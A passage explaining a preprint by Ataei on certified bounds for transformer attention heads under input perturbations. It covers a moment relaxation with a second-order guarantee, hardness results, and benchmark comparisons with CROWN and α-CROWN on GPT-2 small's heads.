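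In general, the gap is at most the sum of three second-order terms: one for the excess attention described above, one for the error in the products of query and key perturbations, and one for the error in the products of weights and values. The second term is zero when the query is fixed.

The error in the last kind of product is small only because the relaxation also includes the condition (a_j − lower end)(upper end − a_j) ≥ 0, which limits the spread of each weight. Ataei tested this on 8,100 small synthetic problems by measuring which power of ε the gap grows with. The median power was between 2.00 and 2.02 with the condition, between 1.10 and 1.35 with a weaker version of it, and between 0.99 and 1.04 for the pattern polytope.

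The best error bound this relaxation can guarantee is second order in ε. If the first key moves in a disc, with one coordinate determining its score and the other its value, the worst case falls strictly inside the score interval, where the chord lies above the curve. Ataei proves that the gap in this example is at least a fixed multiple of ε² for small ε, and reports computed gaps of 0.008ε² to 0.012ε².

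Solvers return approximate answers, and an answer that is slightly too low is not a sound upper bound. In 230 of the 60,154 problems in an early run, the solver's result fell below a value that the relaxation allows. Ataei therefore recomputes a bound from the solver's dual solution, which is a set of multipliers for the constraints. The calculation is valid whatever the multipliers are, and it adds an allowance for rounding.

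### Where the computational difficulty lies

With a fixed query, a verifier can compute the exact worst case even when scores and values move together. The output can reach a level v if and only if the sum of exp(s_j)(c_j − v) over all keys can reach zero. Each term depends only on its own token, so the verifier maximises each term separately and adjusts v until the maxima sum to zero.

In the two-key example with v = 0.665, the fixed key contributes −0.665. The moving key contributes at most 0.905 × 0.735, or 0.665, at x = −0.2. Their sum is therefore at most zero, and it reaches zero at that point, so 0.665 is the exact maximum.

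The same method handles lists of permitted word substitutions for any query, since the verifier can try each candidate for the query in turn.

The problem becomes NP-hard when the query and a key both vary in boxes, even with two tokens and fixed values. If the values are 1 and 0, the output is the first weight, which rises with the difference between the two scores. Maximising the output therefore means maximising a sum of products of query entries and key entries, where each entry is between −1 and 1. Ataei shows that this includes the maximum cut problem, which is the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with the most links between them.

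Approximation is also hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always keep its gap below 1/200 of the output's range when the score between the two tokens varies by 1.12 to 2. This is consistent with the second-order guarantee because that guarantee is useful only when the score intervals are narrow.

Both the easy and the hard versions of the problem include the softmax. With fixed values and independent scores, sorting solves the problem exactly. It becomes hard when both factors of a query-key product can change. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is when tokens vary in balls and either a row has more than two keys or the values vary.

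### Results on GPT-2 small

The tests on GPT-2 small's 144 heads use five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Ataei lets each token's vector move within a ball whose radius is a small percentage of the vector's length. The goal is to bound the component of the head's output along its output on the unaltered prompt. The comparison with other verifiers uses the fifth token as the query, so each row has five keys.

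The table shows the median gap as a percentage of the range over which the output moves. "Combined" is the smaller of the greedy bound and the moment relaxation.

| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Greedy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 17.2 | 0.39 |
| Fixed | 0.5% | 5.3 | 4.2 | 18.1 | 1.0 |
| Fixed | 1% | 11.3 | 9.0 | 19.3 | 2.2 |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5 | 19.9 | 21.5 | 4.8 |
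| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3 | 7.2 | 20.5 | 0.93 |
| Varying | 0.2% | 18.6 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 1.9 |
| Varying | 0.5% | 63.6 | 52.7 | 23.3 | 4.8 |
| Varying | 1% | 217 | 172 | 26.9 | 9.8 |

The combined bound was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 cases, and at least twice as tight in 96% of them. The median ratio of CROWN's gap to the combined bound's gap was between 4.4 and 4.7 with a fixed query. With a varying query, it rose from 7.8 at the smallest radius to 22 at the largest. Giving α-CROWN up to 500 optimisation steps changed its median ratio by less than 0.1%.

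The greedy column is the most informative one for the sum-to-one constraint. The greedy method enforces the constraint exactly but ignores how scores and values vary together. CROWN tracks this connection by carrying linear functions of the tokens through the head, but the version Ataei used bounds each weight with Wei and colleagues' convex bounds, without the constraint. At the smallest radius in the table, CROWN's gap is about a ninth of the greedy one with a fixed query and about two fifths with a varying one, so ignoring the connection loosens the bounds more there than omitting the constraint. CROWN's gap then grows roughly with the square of the radius, and with a varying query it overtakes the greedy gap between radii of 0.2% and 0.5%. A verifier limited to fast methods should run both and keep the tighter bound.

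Ataei measured the gaps in the fixed-query rows against exact worst cases. No exact answer was available for the other rows, so Ataei used the largest output that repeated local searches found. If the searches missed the true maximum, those gaps are too large.

Accuracy declines quickly because GPT-2's attention is sensitive. At a radius of 1%, in a typical case, the upper end of at least one weight interval is about 14 times the lower end. For queries at the fifth, ninth and thirteenth tokens, the moment relaxation's median gap at that radius was 13.5% of the output's movement, and only 37% of cases had a gap of 10% or less. Splitting score intervals and bounding each part separately, with 24 relaxations per head, reduced the median gap on one prompt from 8.7% to 2.0%.

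The moment relaxation is slow. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case and α-CROWN took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds, while the moment relaxation took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one. With a varying query, the median rose to 115 seconds for nine keys and 382 seconds for thirteen, because the matrix grows with every token. These times were measured with an exact reduction from 768 dimensions per token to 192 already applied. Ataei proposes a version that grows linearly with the number of keys and keeps the second-order guarantee, but has not measured how much precision it loses.

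The relaxation is hardly needed in practice when the query is fixed, since the exact method takes a median of 0.13 seconds. It is mainly useful when the query varies, because computing an exact answer may then be infeasible.

The guarantees cover one head at a time, so they do not prove that GPT-2's next word stays the same. The perturbations apply to the tokens after layer normalisation, and the balls include vectors that layer normalisation could never produce. A change to the words or embeddings would first have to pass through that step and any earlier layers. The paper is a preprint, but Ataei has published the code and the exact worst cases, so the fixed-query results are easy to check.

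### What happens across a whole block

Ataei attributes CROWN's looseness to bounding one operation at a time. Over a disc of radius ε, x² + y² never exceeds ε². Bounding the two squares separately gives ε² for each and 2ε² in total, because they reach their maxima at different points. The excess grows with the number of operations that cannot all reach their maxima together. Layer normalisation in GPT-2 small computes the variance of 768 entries, and bounding the second-order part of that variance entry by entry overestimates it by a factor of 767. Adjusting the slopes of the linear bounds does not remove this excess when there is a single layer of such operations.

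To test the explanation, Ataei perturbed one token at the input of a GPT-2 block and subtracted the linear part of the block's response, leaving the second-order effect on a head in the next block. For 132 such cases, the theory predicted that bounding operations separately would overestimate the effect by a median factor of 140. At the two smaller radii tested, CROWN's bounds were between 1.26 and 2.34 times the predicted values, and the rank correlation between predicted and measured looseness was 0.98. Within a single head, CROWN's gap was typically 4 to 20 times that of the moment relaxation. The much larger factor for a block suggests that coupled bounds would help most in deep networks, but Ataei has built them only for single heads.
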